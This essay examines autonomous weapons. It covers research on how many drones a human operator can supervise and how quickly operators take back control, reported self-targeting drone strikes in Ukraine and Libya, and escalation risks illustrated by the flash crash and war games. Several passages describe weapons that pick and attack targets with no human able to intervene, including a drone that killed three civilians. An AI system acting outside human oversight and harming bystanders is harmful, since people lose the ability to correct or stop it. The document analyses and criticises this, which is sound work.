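One operator can supervise only a limited number of drones because each drone periodically needs attention. Suppose a drone can work alone for *N* minutes and then needs *I* minutes of attention. During one cycle of *N* + *I* minutes, the operator can attend to (*N* + *I*)/*I* drones, which equals *N*/*I* + 1. If each drone works alone for eight minutes and needs two minutes of attention, one person can handle five.

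This assumes that the operator turns to each drone without delay and immediately understands what it is doing. If the operator first needs *W* minutes to notice the drone and catch up, the capacity falls to *N*/(*I* + *W*) + 1. With a delay of two minutes, the same operator can handle three drones instead of five. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that including such delays cut predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. Capacity fell by 36 percent even when the vehicles acted without waiting for approval and the operator could veto their actions.

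*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* concluded that one experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones but could control the missions of no more than three. The smaller number matters more for stopping a mistaken attack, because a drone whose engine and radio are working perfectly may still be attacking the wrong truck, and the operator has to follow the mission to notice.

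### Taking back control

The closest large body of data on people resuming control comes from self-driving cars. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator, often reading or using a phone, while the car drives itself. The car then sounds an alarm, and researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake or steer. In a 2019 review of 129 such studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average of about 2.7 seconds, although the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone and faster if they had taken over from the car before.

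Drivers take longer when nothing forces them to hurry. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control from an automated car in ordinary traffic, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The average time may therefore be a poor guide to safety, because a weapon can do its worst damage while a slow operator is in charge.

People can respond quickly but badly when they take over from an automated system. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before they steered steadily again. Weapon operators face the same problem if they have to redirect a weapon or pick out which of ten drones is faulty, but not if they only have to press a stop button.

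The alarm in these experiments also alerts drivers to the problem, so they don't have to notice it themselves. Noticing the problem is one of the five steps needed to stop a weapon, and operators get no such alarm when a weapon misidentifies its target.

In experiments published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable self-driving car on a test track. The researchers explained the car's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road. After about half an hour, the car headed toward a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car and did not avoid it. Twenty-one drivers, or 28 percent, hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it. Making an operator watch the screen therefore does not ensure that the operator will act.

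### What makes supervisors better

The best-supported remedy is to give each supervisor less to do. Parasuraman's volunteers caught the engine failures when they had no other tasks. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found three drones manageable and more than six difficult, but coped better when they could direct drones in teams instead of one at a time. Directing teams reduces the workload, but this finding does not show that people would notice one faulty drone in a team.

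Breaks and feedback help with fading attention. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. Telling people whether they had caught or missed each signal also helped. Armies could give operators similar feedback by inserting false targets into their work and reporting their scores afterward, as airport security services do with images of weapons in X-rayed luggage.

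Well-timed warnings can greatly improve supervision. One group of researchers tracked the eye movements of people supervising several drones and used the data to predict when someone was about to overlook a drone entering a dangerous area. Alerts at those moments halved the damage to the drones. The alerts were possible because the computer had the locations of the dangerous areas, so it could not have given the same warning about a target that it had misidentified itself.

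Requiring approval may work better than allowing a veto. Cummings and colleagues report that in experiments by Heath Ruff and others with up to four drones, operators who had to approve the computer's plans performed better and understood the situation better than operators who had a limited time to reject them. But with many drones, requests for approval pile up and performance drops.

Explanations have a less certain effect. More detail made the Israeli participants as willing to accept the AI's information as a human officer's, which helps only when the information is right. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs make people check the answer independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Adding recommendations may not help either. Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 students a paper mock-up of a display for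 redirecting Tomahawk missiles, with or without the computer's recommendations. They concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance, and they kept automation to a minimum for that decision.

Training probably helps, though nobody has measured how much of the West Point cadets' advantage came from it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that organizations set standards for how well users must understand a system before they operate it. It also warns that displays contribute to automation bias even among airline pilots, who are some of the most thoroughly trained users of automation. Training can also make the problem worse, as it did for the Patriot crews, who were taught to trust the system.

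### Nominal supervision and harmful vetoes

Some critics argue that a person who supervises an AI weapon has control in name only. Wood and Rebera point out that being in or on the loop does not guarantee the ability to intervene, since people may misunderstand the system or be too slow. War on the Rocks (2026) adds that an AI system can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. But if the system has already removed the other targets from the list, even a skeptical commander cannot choose them.

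The experiments do not support the strongest version of this claim. West Point cadets rarely followed a wrong recommendation when they had a clear picture, and 55 of Victor's 76 drivers avoided the obstacle. People catch many errors when they can see the evidence, have few other tasks and have recently seen the machine fail. The critics have a stronger case when a person has approved hundreds of correct recommendations or sees only the machine's conclusion.

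A skeptical supervisor can also do harm. Suppose a weapon makes 1,000 attacks, of which 10 are wrong, and its supervisor halts 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the correct ones. The supervisor prevents 8 wrong attacks but also stops 99 correct ones. If the weapon attacks parked trucks, an army may accept that loss. If it defends a ship, each of the 99 halted shots could have destroyed an incoming missile. The right amount of skepticism depends on what the weapon is used for, and a crew that supervises both kinds would need different habits for each.

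Most participants in these experiments were volunteers who knew that researchers were observing them, and unlike in war, nobody died when they made a mistake. These conditions could bias the results in either direction. Real stakes might make operators check more carefully, but fear and exhaustion could have the opposite effect, as they did aboard the Vincennes. The machines also made frequent errors, which probably made participants more alert than they would be after months with a reliable weapon.

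None of these experiments included an enemy trying to mislead the supervisor. The Australian cadets lost trust after a single error, which suggests that an enemy could use cheap decoys to make a weapon err in harmless ways until its operators ignored its correct warnings. If the operators instead learned that the weapon was nearly always right, the enemy could save its best decoy until they stopped checking.

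## Autonomous weapons used in recent wars

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The drone was a Molniya ("lightning"), a cheap fixed-wing type that resembles a model airplane. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Russian operators had programmed it to fly to that gas station, but the drone itself selected the target there, most likely propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and exploded near people sheltering below.

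Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. Investigators had wreckage and a computer they could read, while earlier claims about autonomous attacks rest mostly on one person's word or an ambiguous sentence.

### What the wreckage shows

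The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators think these drones were autonomous. Their findings support different parts of that conclusion, and outsiders have been able to check only some of the findings.

| Finding | What it supports | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna and no radio signals | Nobody was steering the drone by radio | Ukrainian officials and investigators |
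| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software | The drone could analyze what it saw in flight | Nvidia, from photographs of the modules in two other drones |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could navigate by landmarks | Ukrainian officials and investigators |
| Code showing which types of object to attack, such as propane tanks | The drone could pick a target by its type | Ukrainian officials and investigators |

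The first three findings would also fit a drone that flies to programmed coordinates and uses its camera only to stay on course. The Jetson Orin is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars and has many uses. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in a Russian cruise missile. The claim that the Molniya selected its own target therefore depends on the code, which the public knows only from Ukrainian descriptions. The code shows what the software could recognize, but not which object the drone was heading for when it hit the wall.

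Officials showed New York Times reporters two similar drones that had failed to explode. The reporters photographed the computer in each, and Nvidia identified it. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

Ukraine is at war with Russia and would benefit if other governments tightened controls on chips, so its account needs some caution. However, similar reports, also from the Ukrainian side, appeared before the deaths of 6 July, so nobody could have invented them to explain those deaths. On 1 July, BlackSeaNews' *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (2026) reported that the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defense minister, had published photographs of a Molniya that hit a target but had no control antenna. *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike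 Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) quotes him as saying that it carried "only a camera and a computer".

There is good evidence that Russia was flying Molniya drones with onboard computers and no radio control. The one that killed three people was probably choosing its own target, but this has not been independently confirmed.

### A chosen site and an unchosen target

A person selected the gas station, and this drone selected a propane tank there. Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on which of the two counts as its target.

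The Pentagon's wording allows the first reading, because the tanks at one named gas station are arguably a "specific target group". The second is favored by the ICRC's 2021 statement, which Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, because it emphasizes whether the user chose the specific target. The Molniya's operators knew which gas station the drone would attack, but apparently not which object it would pick there.

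On balance, the drone fits the definition, because its software made a choice that no person had made or could review. But that choice was much smaller than the one a Harpy makes when it searches forty square kilometers for a radar. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects."

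The operators had therefore applied one of the limits people recommend for autonomous weapons, a small search area. This restricted which targets the drone could choose, but not where it would explode if it crashed while flying through a city on the way there.

### Foreseeing the crash and calling it off

The operators could predict which site the drone would attack and roughly when. They may not have predicted the crash, but it was a failure of flying rather than of target selection. Without a record of the flight, nobody can tell whether the drone misjudged the building's height, turned toward the tanks while the building was still in the way, or had some unrelated fault. An early turn toward the tanks would matter most, because the drone's choice of target would then have put it on a path nobody had planned.

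Anyone who sends half a dozen experimental aircraft into a city should expect that some may hit buildings, as drones with human pilots sometimes do. A successful attack might also have killed people by blowing up propane tanks at a city gas station. Ukrainian air-defense officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at gas station pumps and tanks, and at military recruitment centers. The strike is weak evidence that autonomous weapons surprise careful users, because there is no sign that these users were trying to spare civilians.

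Clearly, nobody could have called the drone off after launch, because it had no antenna to receive orders. A pilot watching its video might have seen the building and turned away, as the F-15E crew did over Kosovo, although a Russian pilot might have flown on. The damage each drone could do was limited mainly because it could explode only once.

Removing the antenna also makes the drone harder for its enemies to stop, because they have no control link to jam. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warned that these Molniyas might evade conventional drone detectors. Many detectors work by picking up a drone's radio signals, so people on the ground may get less time to take cover. Defenders can still shoot the drones down, as Ukrainian units first did in late June with small interceptor drones, according to sUAS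 News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026).

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known earlier case dates from March 2020, when the forces of Libya's UN-recognized government, backed by Turkey, were driving back troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. A UN Panel of Experts reported in 2021 that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. The panel wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

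The panel did not say that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone, as KPBS (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) both pointed out. The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapon carried out any given attack, and a weapon that can work without a link may still have had one. News outlets nevertheless announced that robots might have hunted people down on their own for the first time. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defense systems in the text that Rešlová reproduces beside The Verge's article, but The Verge took it to mean casualties among Haftar's forces.

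Experts who read the same passage disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, who had written about the case for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought it "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the drone could work autonomously but that outsiders did not know whether it had. Long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the battle, which makes it harder to tell which weapon caused which casualties.

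Wreckage might not have shown whether the Kargu-2 was used autonomously. Kallenborn said, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," because the difference is in the programming. In Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, the missing antenna at least ruled out a pilot using radio.

The Harpy, the standard example of an autonomous weapon, has an uncertain combat record too. Its maker advertises it as autonomous, but Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, say it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded such weapons in an autonomous mode. In that mode, the Harpy's errors should be easier to anticipate than the Kargu-2's. Kallenborn points out that a child walking down the street will not be carrying a high-powered radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

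### "Terminator mode"

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that Ukrainian forces had tested ten self-targeting drones near the town of Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the quadcopters flew three to five kilometers in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets. Kokhanovskyy said they killed several Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck.

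The drones had no video feed or other link once launched. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, "Everything it sees will be killed." That would include any civilian who had stayed behind and any soldier trying to surrender.

The claim comes from one person who makes drones for a living, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says confirmation is unlikely, because Ukraine officially has no weapons that select and attack targets without a person. The drones sent back no video, so someone must have learned the results another way, perhaps from a reconnaissance drone.

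Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test. Tom's Hardware reported that one academic inferred from this that the test must have shown that keeping a human in the loop works better militarily. Ukraine's ban on such attacks would explain the decision equally well. Officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with drone companies.

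### Loitering munitions and their makers' claims

Bode and Watts used public sources to look for a pattern across 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. Their *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) records what each weapon can do automatically. They also examined how armies had used loitering munitions in Libya, in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and in Ukraine.

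Makers advertise most of these weapons as semi-autonomous. The operator is supposed to approve each attack, watch through a two-way link, and abort if conditions change. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 weapons, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3.

Bode and Watts nevertheless argue that automation has already reduced operators' control, and that long searches over wide areas may leave operators in control mostly in name. They are also concerned that armies use these weapons against people and in towns, and that the explosions can affect a wide area. The size of the explosion depends less on autonomy, since the same warhead would do the same damage on a drone that a person steers.

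Bode and Watts inferred these risks from how the weapons work and how armies used them. They did not measure how often the weapons attacked the wrong targets, and they say they cannot judge precisely how much control operators have because public data has gaps. An operator who approves a target after studying a clear picture has much more control than one who clicks on a blurred shape, but manufacturers would advertise both weapons as having a human in the loop.

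Bode and Watts, in a post for the ICRC (2023), note that information about loitering munitions often comes from sources linked to the makers and can serve their commercial aims. They give the Kargu-2 as an example. They also quote the head of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Company statements like this are poor evidence of how soldiers use a weapon, because a company has reason to emphasize autonomy to customers worried about jamming and human control to customers worried about the law.

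In a report published three years before the Zaporizhzhia strike, Bode and Watts recommended that states keep machine learning out of the targeting functions of loitering munitions and keep autonomous loitering munitions out of populated areas. If the Ukrainian account is right, using the Molniya in the strike would have gone against both recommendations.

### How jamming moves decisions on board

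A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio while watching its video. The signal is often worst just before impact, because the drone is descending behind trees and buildings and getting closer to the enemy's jammers. With "last-mile" guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the onboard computer then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers toward it. Because the pilot chooses the target, the drone is only semi-autonomous.

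Both sides in Ukraine use drones that can finish an attack in this way, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, says they became more common at the front during 2025. Meduza describes last-mile guidance as the only use of machine vision that had reached a large scale before the newer drones appeared.

Turning a drone with last-mile guidance into a self-targeting one takes little new hardware, because the camera and computer are already on board. Designers have to add software that can recognize a type of object without a pilot marking it, and a rule for choosing among the objects it finds, after which they can leave out the antenna.

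An army can counter jamming without making its drones autonomous. Some drones trail a fiber-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, which jammers cannot block. But such a drone can fly only as far as its cable allows, and it still needs a pilot. Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets, which gives armies another reason to do without them.

Nobody outside the Russian and Ukrainian militaries knows how many attacks drones have made on targets they chose themselves. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing drones that choose their own targets over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, sending them in waves. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, said Ukraine was testing its own in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests as of August. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites commanders who attribute up to 70 to 80 percent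 of casualties to drones, of which the two sides have deployed millions. The casualty figure covers all kinds of drones, most of which attack targets that people have chosen.

### Do they hit better?

Supporters of onboard guidance say it hits targets more often than a pilot fighting jamming, and the available estimates support them. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, estimated that year that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. If the other 20 to 40 percent reached them, Bondar's figure for autonomous navigation would be about a twofold to fourfold improvement. None of these numbers comes from a controlled trial, and crews may save their better drones for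 better conditions or more important targets.

A higher hit rate can protect bystanders as well as save money, because fewer drones crash or explode away from their targets. An army that wants to hit 15 vehicles needs about 100 drones if 15 percent of them hit, and the other 85 miss. If 75 percent hit, it needs 20 drones and five miss.

Bondar's figures mostly describe drones attacking targets that people had already chosen. A drone that selects its own target can also fail by flying accurately into the wrong object. An army that counts every impact as a hit would record that as a success. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published figures on how often its drones select the wrong target.

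Kramer reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to have AI. They argue that an artillery shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit, while a weapon with a camera can make a decision before it strikes. This argument is good when a drone replaces a shell that the army would otherwise have fired at the same place, but weaker when the drone allows an attack that the army could not have carried out before. The camera also helps bystanders only if the designers have trained the software to recognize them and turn away; a drone trained only to find propane tanks will not react to a person standing beside one.

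### A test in Sweden

In a Swedish test in January 2026, which the technology press reported in September, a self-targeting drone worked under much easier conditions. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) describes a small BAE Systems drone flying over a snowy test range with software from the Swedish company Scaleout. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

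Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that people had set the mission's limits and that the drone relied on a map a person had drawn. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but did not intervene. The drone was therefore a supervised autonomous weapon, and its operators had a means of stopping it that the Molniya's operators lacked.

The drone recognized vehicles and ranked them by their value as targets. That value depends on the battle, so an engineering vehicle that clears obstacles may be the best target on the day of an assault and a poor one a week later. A ranking set before launch will reflect what the drone's designers or users expected, and the drone will keep following it even if the situation changes.

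One successful attack is very little evidence of reliability, since even a drone that failed 95 percent of the time would pass one test in twenty. The range also had no enemy trying to deceive the software. BAE's press release about the demonstration did not mention the hit, so the public has few details from the maker to check.

### Failures that leave no record

Armies usually learn how often a weapon fails by looking at what it hit. The crew of a piloted drone can watch its video until the signal stops, but a drone without a link sends nothing back. If it attacks the wrong truck, the explosion may destroy the only record of why. Small Wars Journal warns that the lack of operator logs and video will make it harder to review an attack or establish who was responsible. The side that launched the drone also loses the information it needs to correct the software and better predict the next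 attack.

The wrecks that investigators recover are not a representative sample. Computers are most likely to survive in drones that crashed, failed to explode or were brought down by an interceptor. Investigators also need to reach the wreckage, which is difficult near the front. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia became known because they happened in a city under Ukrainian control, where officials could collect the debris and reporters could visit. If the same drone had killed three people in a field behind the front line, it might have been taken for an ordinary piloted drone. Publicity can also make mistaken strikes seem more common than they are, since a drone that correctly hits a military truck rarely makes the news.

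Investigators could read the Molniya's code only because Russia had not encrypted it. Russia now knows what they found and could easily encrypt the code in later drones. Investigators who recover one intact might then learn only that it has a camera and a computer but no antenna, which would not show whether a person or the software had chosen its target.

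## War games, simulations and the risk of escalation

If an autonomous weapon sinks a patrol boat, the boat's government may be unable to tell whether anyone ordered the attack, and it may have only hours to decide how to respond. Many writers fear that such incidents will cause *inadvertent escalation*, in which a conflict grows because of acts that nobody intended to escalate it.

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an autonomous weapon widened a war between states, so researchers rely on theory, comparisons with stock markets and nuclear false alarms, and war games, in which people play the governments in an invented crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, judges that even weak empirical claims about how AI will affect the risk of nuclear war are hard to make.

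### Attacks that nobody ordered

Two attacks during the Iran–Iraq War show how differently governments can interpret a mistake. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq called it an accident, and the United States, which favored Iraq in the war, accepted the explanation. When USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 the next year, Iran's leaders believed the Americans had done it deliberately. But Iran did not widen the war, which suggests that a government that misreads an accident may still decide that retaliating is too dangerous. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later, and some historians think it did so partly because it feared further American attacks.

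Autonomy could make accidents easier or harder to explain. A government whose weapon has malfunctioned can truthfully blame the software, which gives both sides a way to back down. But a government that ordered the attack can say the same thing, and the victim has no way to check. This explanation would also be harder to believe after a common-mode failure, because a hundred identical weapons attacking at once would look deliberate.

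Weapons can also widen a war even when they work as their commanders intend. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird imagines a war in the Baltic region around 2030. NATO sends swarms against Russian air defenses and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel an invading army. Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same networks, so its leaders might conclude that NATO is trying to disarm them, and use nuclear weapons while they still can. Crewed bombers attacking the same targets would create a similar danger, but Laird worries that autonomous weapons would add to an American ability that Russia already fears.

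Laird also worries about pauses in the fighting. A government may slow its attacks to show that it is ready to talk, but weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity could use the lull to advance. This would make a war harder to end as well as harder to limit. CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, also raised this danger. Commanders could prevent it by ordering their weapons to hold fire, if the weapons can still receive orders.

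### Patrols that carry the decision to fire

Rival navies often meet in disputed waters. When a foreign ship comes too close, a captain can turn away, fire a warning shot or ask headquarters for instructions. An armed autonomous boat on the same patrol would follow a rule that someone wrote weeks earlier. If the rule allows it to fire at any vessel that approaches in a threatening way, the government has in effect delegated the decision to start fighting to the software. The leaders who approved the patrol may not know exactly which actions the software classifies as threatening.

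Governments already let a ship's captain decide, in most cases, whether to fire in self-defense. But a captain may know that peace talks began that morning, or recognize a frightened fishing crew, when a machine might not. A rival can also test a machine's rule for firing by sending its own uncrewed boats closer each day until one draws fire.

CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, ran a tabletop game about such encounters, set in the South China Sea six years in the future. An American carrier group was supporting the Philippines against China, and both powers had deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, existing rules for avoiding collisions either leave out uncrewed vehicles or require things they cannot have, such as a lookout on board. The experts concluded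 that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own vehicles even if China refused to. Collisions could still happen, but they would be less likely than if neither side took precautions.

Horowitz doubts that leaders would readily give up such decisions, because they generally avoid limiting their own options over escalation, and militaries like to keep full control of their weapons. This is a good reason to expect restraint in peacetime, when a patrol boat gains little by firing without permission, but a weaker one once fighting has begun and the enemy is jamming communications.

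### Pressure to strike first

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe two opposing swarms of autonomous weapons deployed near each other during a crisis. Each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because the side that waits may lose its weapons before it can use them. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and start a battle that neither government wanted.

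Altmann and Sauer also think swarms would tempt governments to attack deliberately, because swarms could be cheap and hard to defend against, and the attacker would lose no soldiers in the first wave. They acknowledge that none of these features is decisive alone, and that the escalation they describe would not arise against an enemy without comparable weapons. Both belong to a committee that campaigns for robot arms control, and they use the argument to support a ban.

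A simple calculation shows why an advantage for the attacker is dangerous. Suppose a government thinks it would lose 80 units in a war if it struck first, 100 if the enemy did, and nothing if there were peace. If *p* is the probability that the enemy is about to attack, waiting has an expected loss of 100*p*. Striking first has a smaller expected loss only if 100*p* is more than 80, so the government would have to be over 80 percent sure that an attack was coming. If swarms reduced the loss from striking first to 40, it would have to be only 40 percent sure. Each government knows that the other can do the same calculation, which gives it a reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

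Horowitz made a related argument about speed in a 2019 article. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the article focuses on two features of autonomous weapons: faster operation and less human control over choices in battle. Horowitz pointed out in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can bring quicker defeat as well as quicker victory. A government that expects to lose within hours may prepare to use nuclear weapons sooner, or let local commanders decide whether to use them.

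By 2026, Horowitz was giving equal weight to the reasons for doubt. Nuclear powers already plan for losing a conventional war quickly. They also care most about their *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Autonomous weapons may not threaten that capability much. To destroy mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them across a large country and hit them before they moved. Finding submarines would take a huge number of sensors with better batteries than exist today. Horowitz expects governments that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI. But a government may act on its fears about its forces even if those fears are mistaken.

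### The flash crash

Writers who warn of a "flash war" usually compare it to the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, an investment company's program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate based on the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9 percent below its previous close, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

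An automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange stopped the crash there, but many individual shares kept falling for several minutes because they had no such circuit breaker. Regulators introduced one for individual shares the following month. Altmann and Sauer are therefore partly right that circuit breakers suspended trading and prevented further damage, and Defense One is partly right that regulators imposed them after the crash.

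Altmann and Sauer's other example is of two booksellers on Amazon who used programs to price the same out-of-print biology textbook in 2011. One program set its price at 99.8 percent of the other's, and the other set its price at 127 percent of the first's. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 percent every round, until it reached $23.7 million and one of the sellers noticed.

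Opposing weapons could interact in the same way. Suppose one side's software answers each attack with an average of *a* attacks, and the other side's with an average of *b*. After *n* full exchanges, a single mistaken attack has become (*ab*)ⁿ attacks on average. If both numbers are 1.2, then *ab* is 1.44, and 12 exchanges turn one attack into about 80. If both are 0.8, *ab* is 0.64 and the fighting dies out. Speed determines whether people can step in, though it does not change these numbers. Twelve exchanges take half a day if each lasts an hour, and two minutes if each lasts ten seconds.

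Real attacks would not multiply indefinitely, because weapons run out of ammunition and need time to reach their targets. In the calculation, one side can also stop the spiral alone by setting its own response to zero, which makes *ab* zero whatever the enemy does. But that side would have to take an attack without firing back, and few commanders would program a weapon to do that.

An exchange can suspend trading for everyone because it runs the market, and in 2010 the exchanges also canceled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Altmann and Sauer point out that no international authority can force both sides to pause, and the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. Each military can install its own circuit breakers, such as a rule that a swarm may fire a few shots in self-defense but must then wait for a human decision. Rivals could also agree to keep their swarms apart or set up a hotline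 for reporting malfunctions. These measures would provide some of the protection of a market circuit breaker, but each side would have to trust the other to use them.

### Petrov's delay

The usual example of a person preventing a false alarm from escalating is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning center on the night of 26 September 1983. Scharre's book *Army of None* begins with this case and notes that tensions were high because the Soviet military had shot down a civilian airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov's computers showed first one American missile and then four more. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

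Petrov had time to doubt the computers because a missile takes up to 30 minutes to fly between continents, and ground radars would have confirmed a real attack within that time. Altmann and Sauer say that people also caught the other false alarms of the Cold War, including one caused by a training tape, because they had time to check. Two swarms a kilometer apart would leave no time to check. Horowitz adds that someone in Petrov's position today might trust an AI warning system too much to question it, although a system that detected launches sooner would give people longer to think.

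Petrov's case is weaker evidence for human judgment than it seems. He could not launch anything, and the officers above him might also have doubted the alarm. There have been only a few serious false alarms. The crews of the Patriot battery and the Vincennes also show that people under pressure do not always question what they think they see.

### A war game with thinking machines

RAND, an American research institute, ran the best-known war game on this subject for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other in a future crisis in East Asia. Both sides had many autonomous systems. China let AI make many of its decisions but kept crews on many of its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and sent mostly uncrewed vehicles to the front.

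In the account of the moves published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. American and Japanese warships then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim. The ships' missile defenses were set to full autonomy, and China only watched the exercises.

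China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full missile attack on the allied fleet, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The game ended there, but the American players said they might have attacked China's carriers next.

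RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. That is hard to see in the published sequence of moves, in which governments seem to have had time to think. The Sasakawa account gives two other reasons for the escalation. The allies did not understand the objective of China's AI in the blockade, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk because nobody would die. The game is therefore stronger evidence that machines can confuse an opponent's leaders than that they can cause a flash war.

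RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, since fewer deaths mean less reason to retaliate, and most likely when those roles are reversed. But under the safer arrangement, the allies in the war game mostly reacted to China's moves and lost the initiative.

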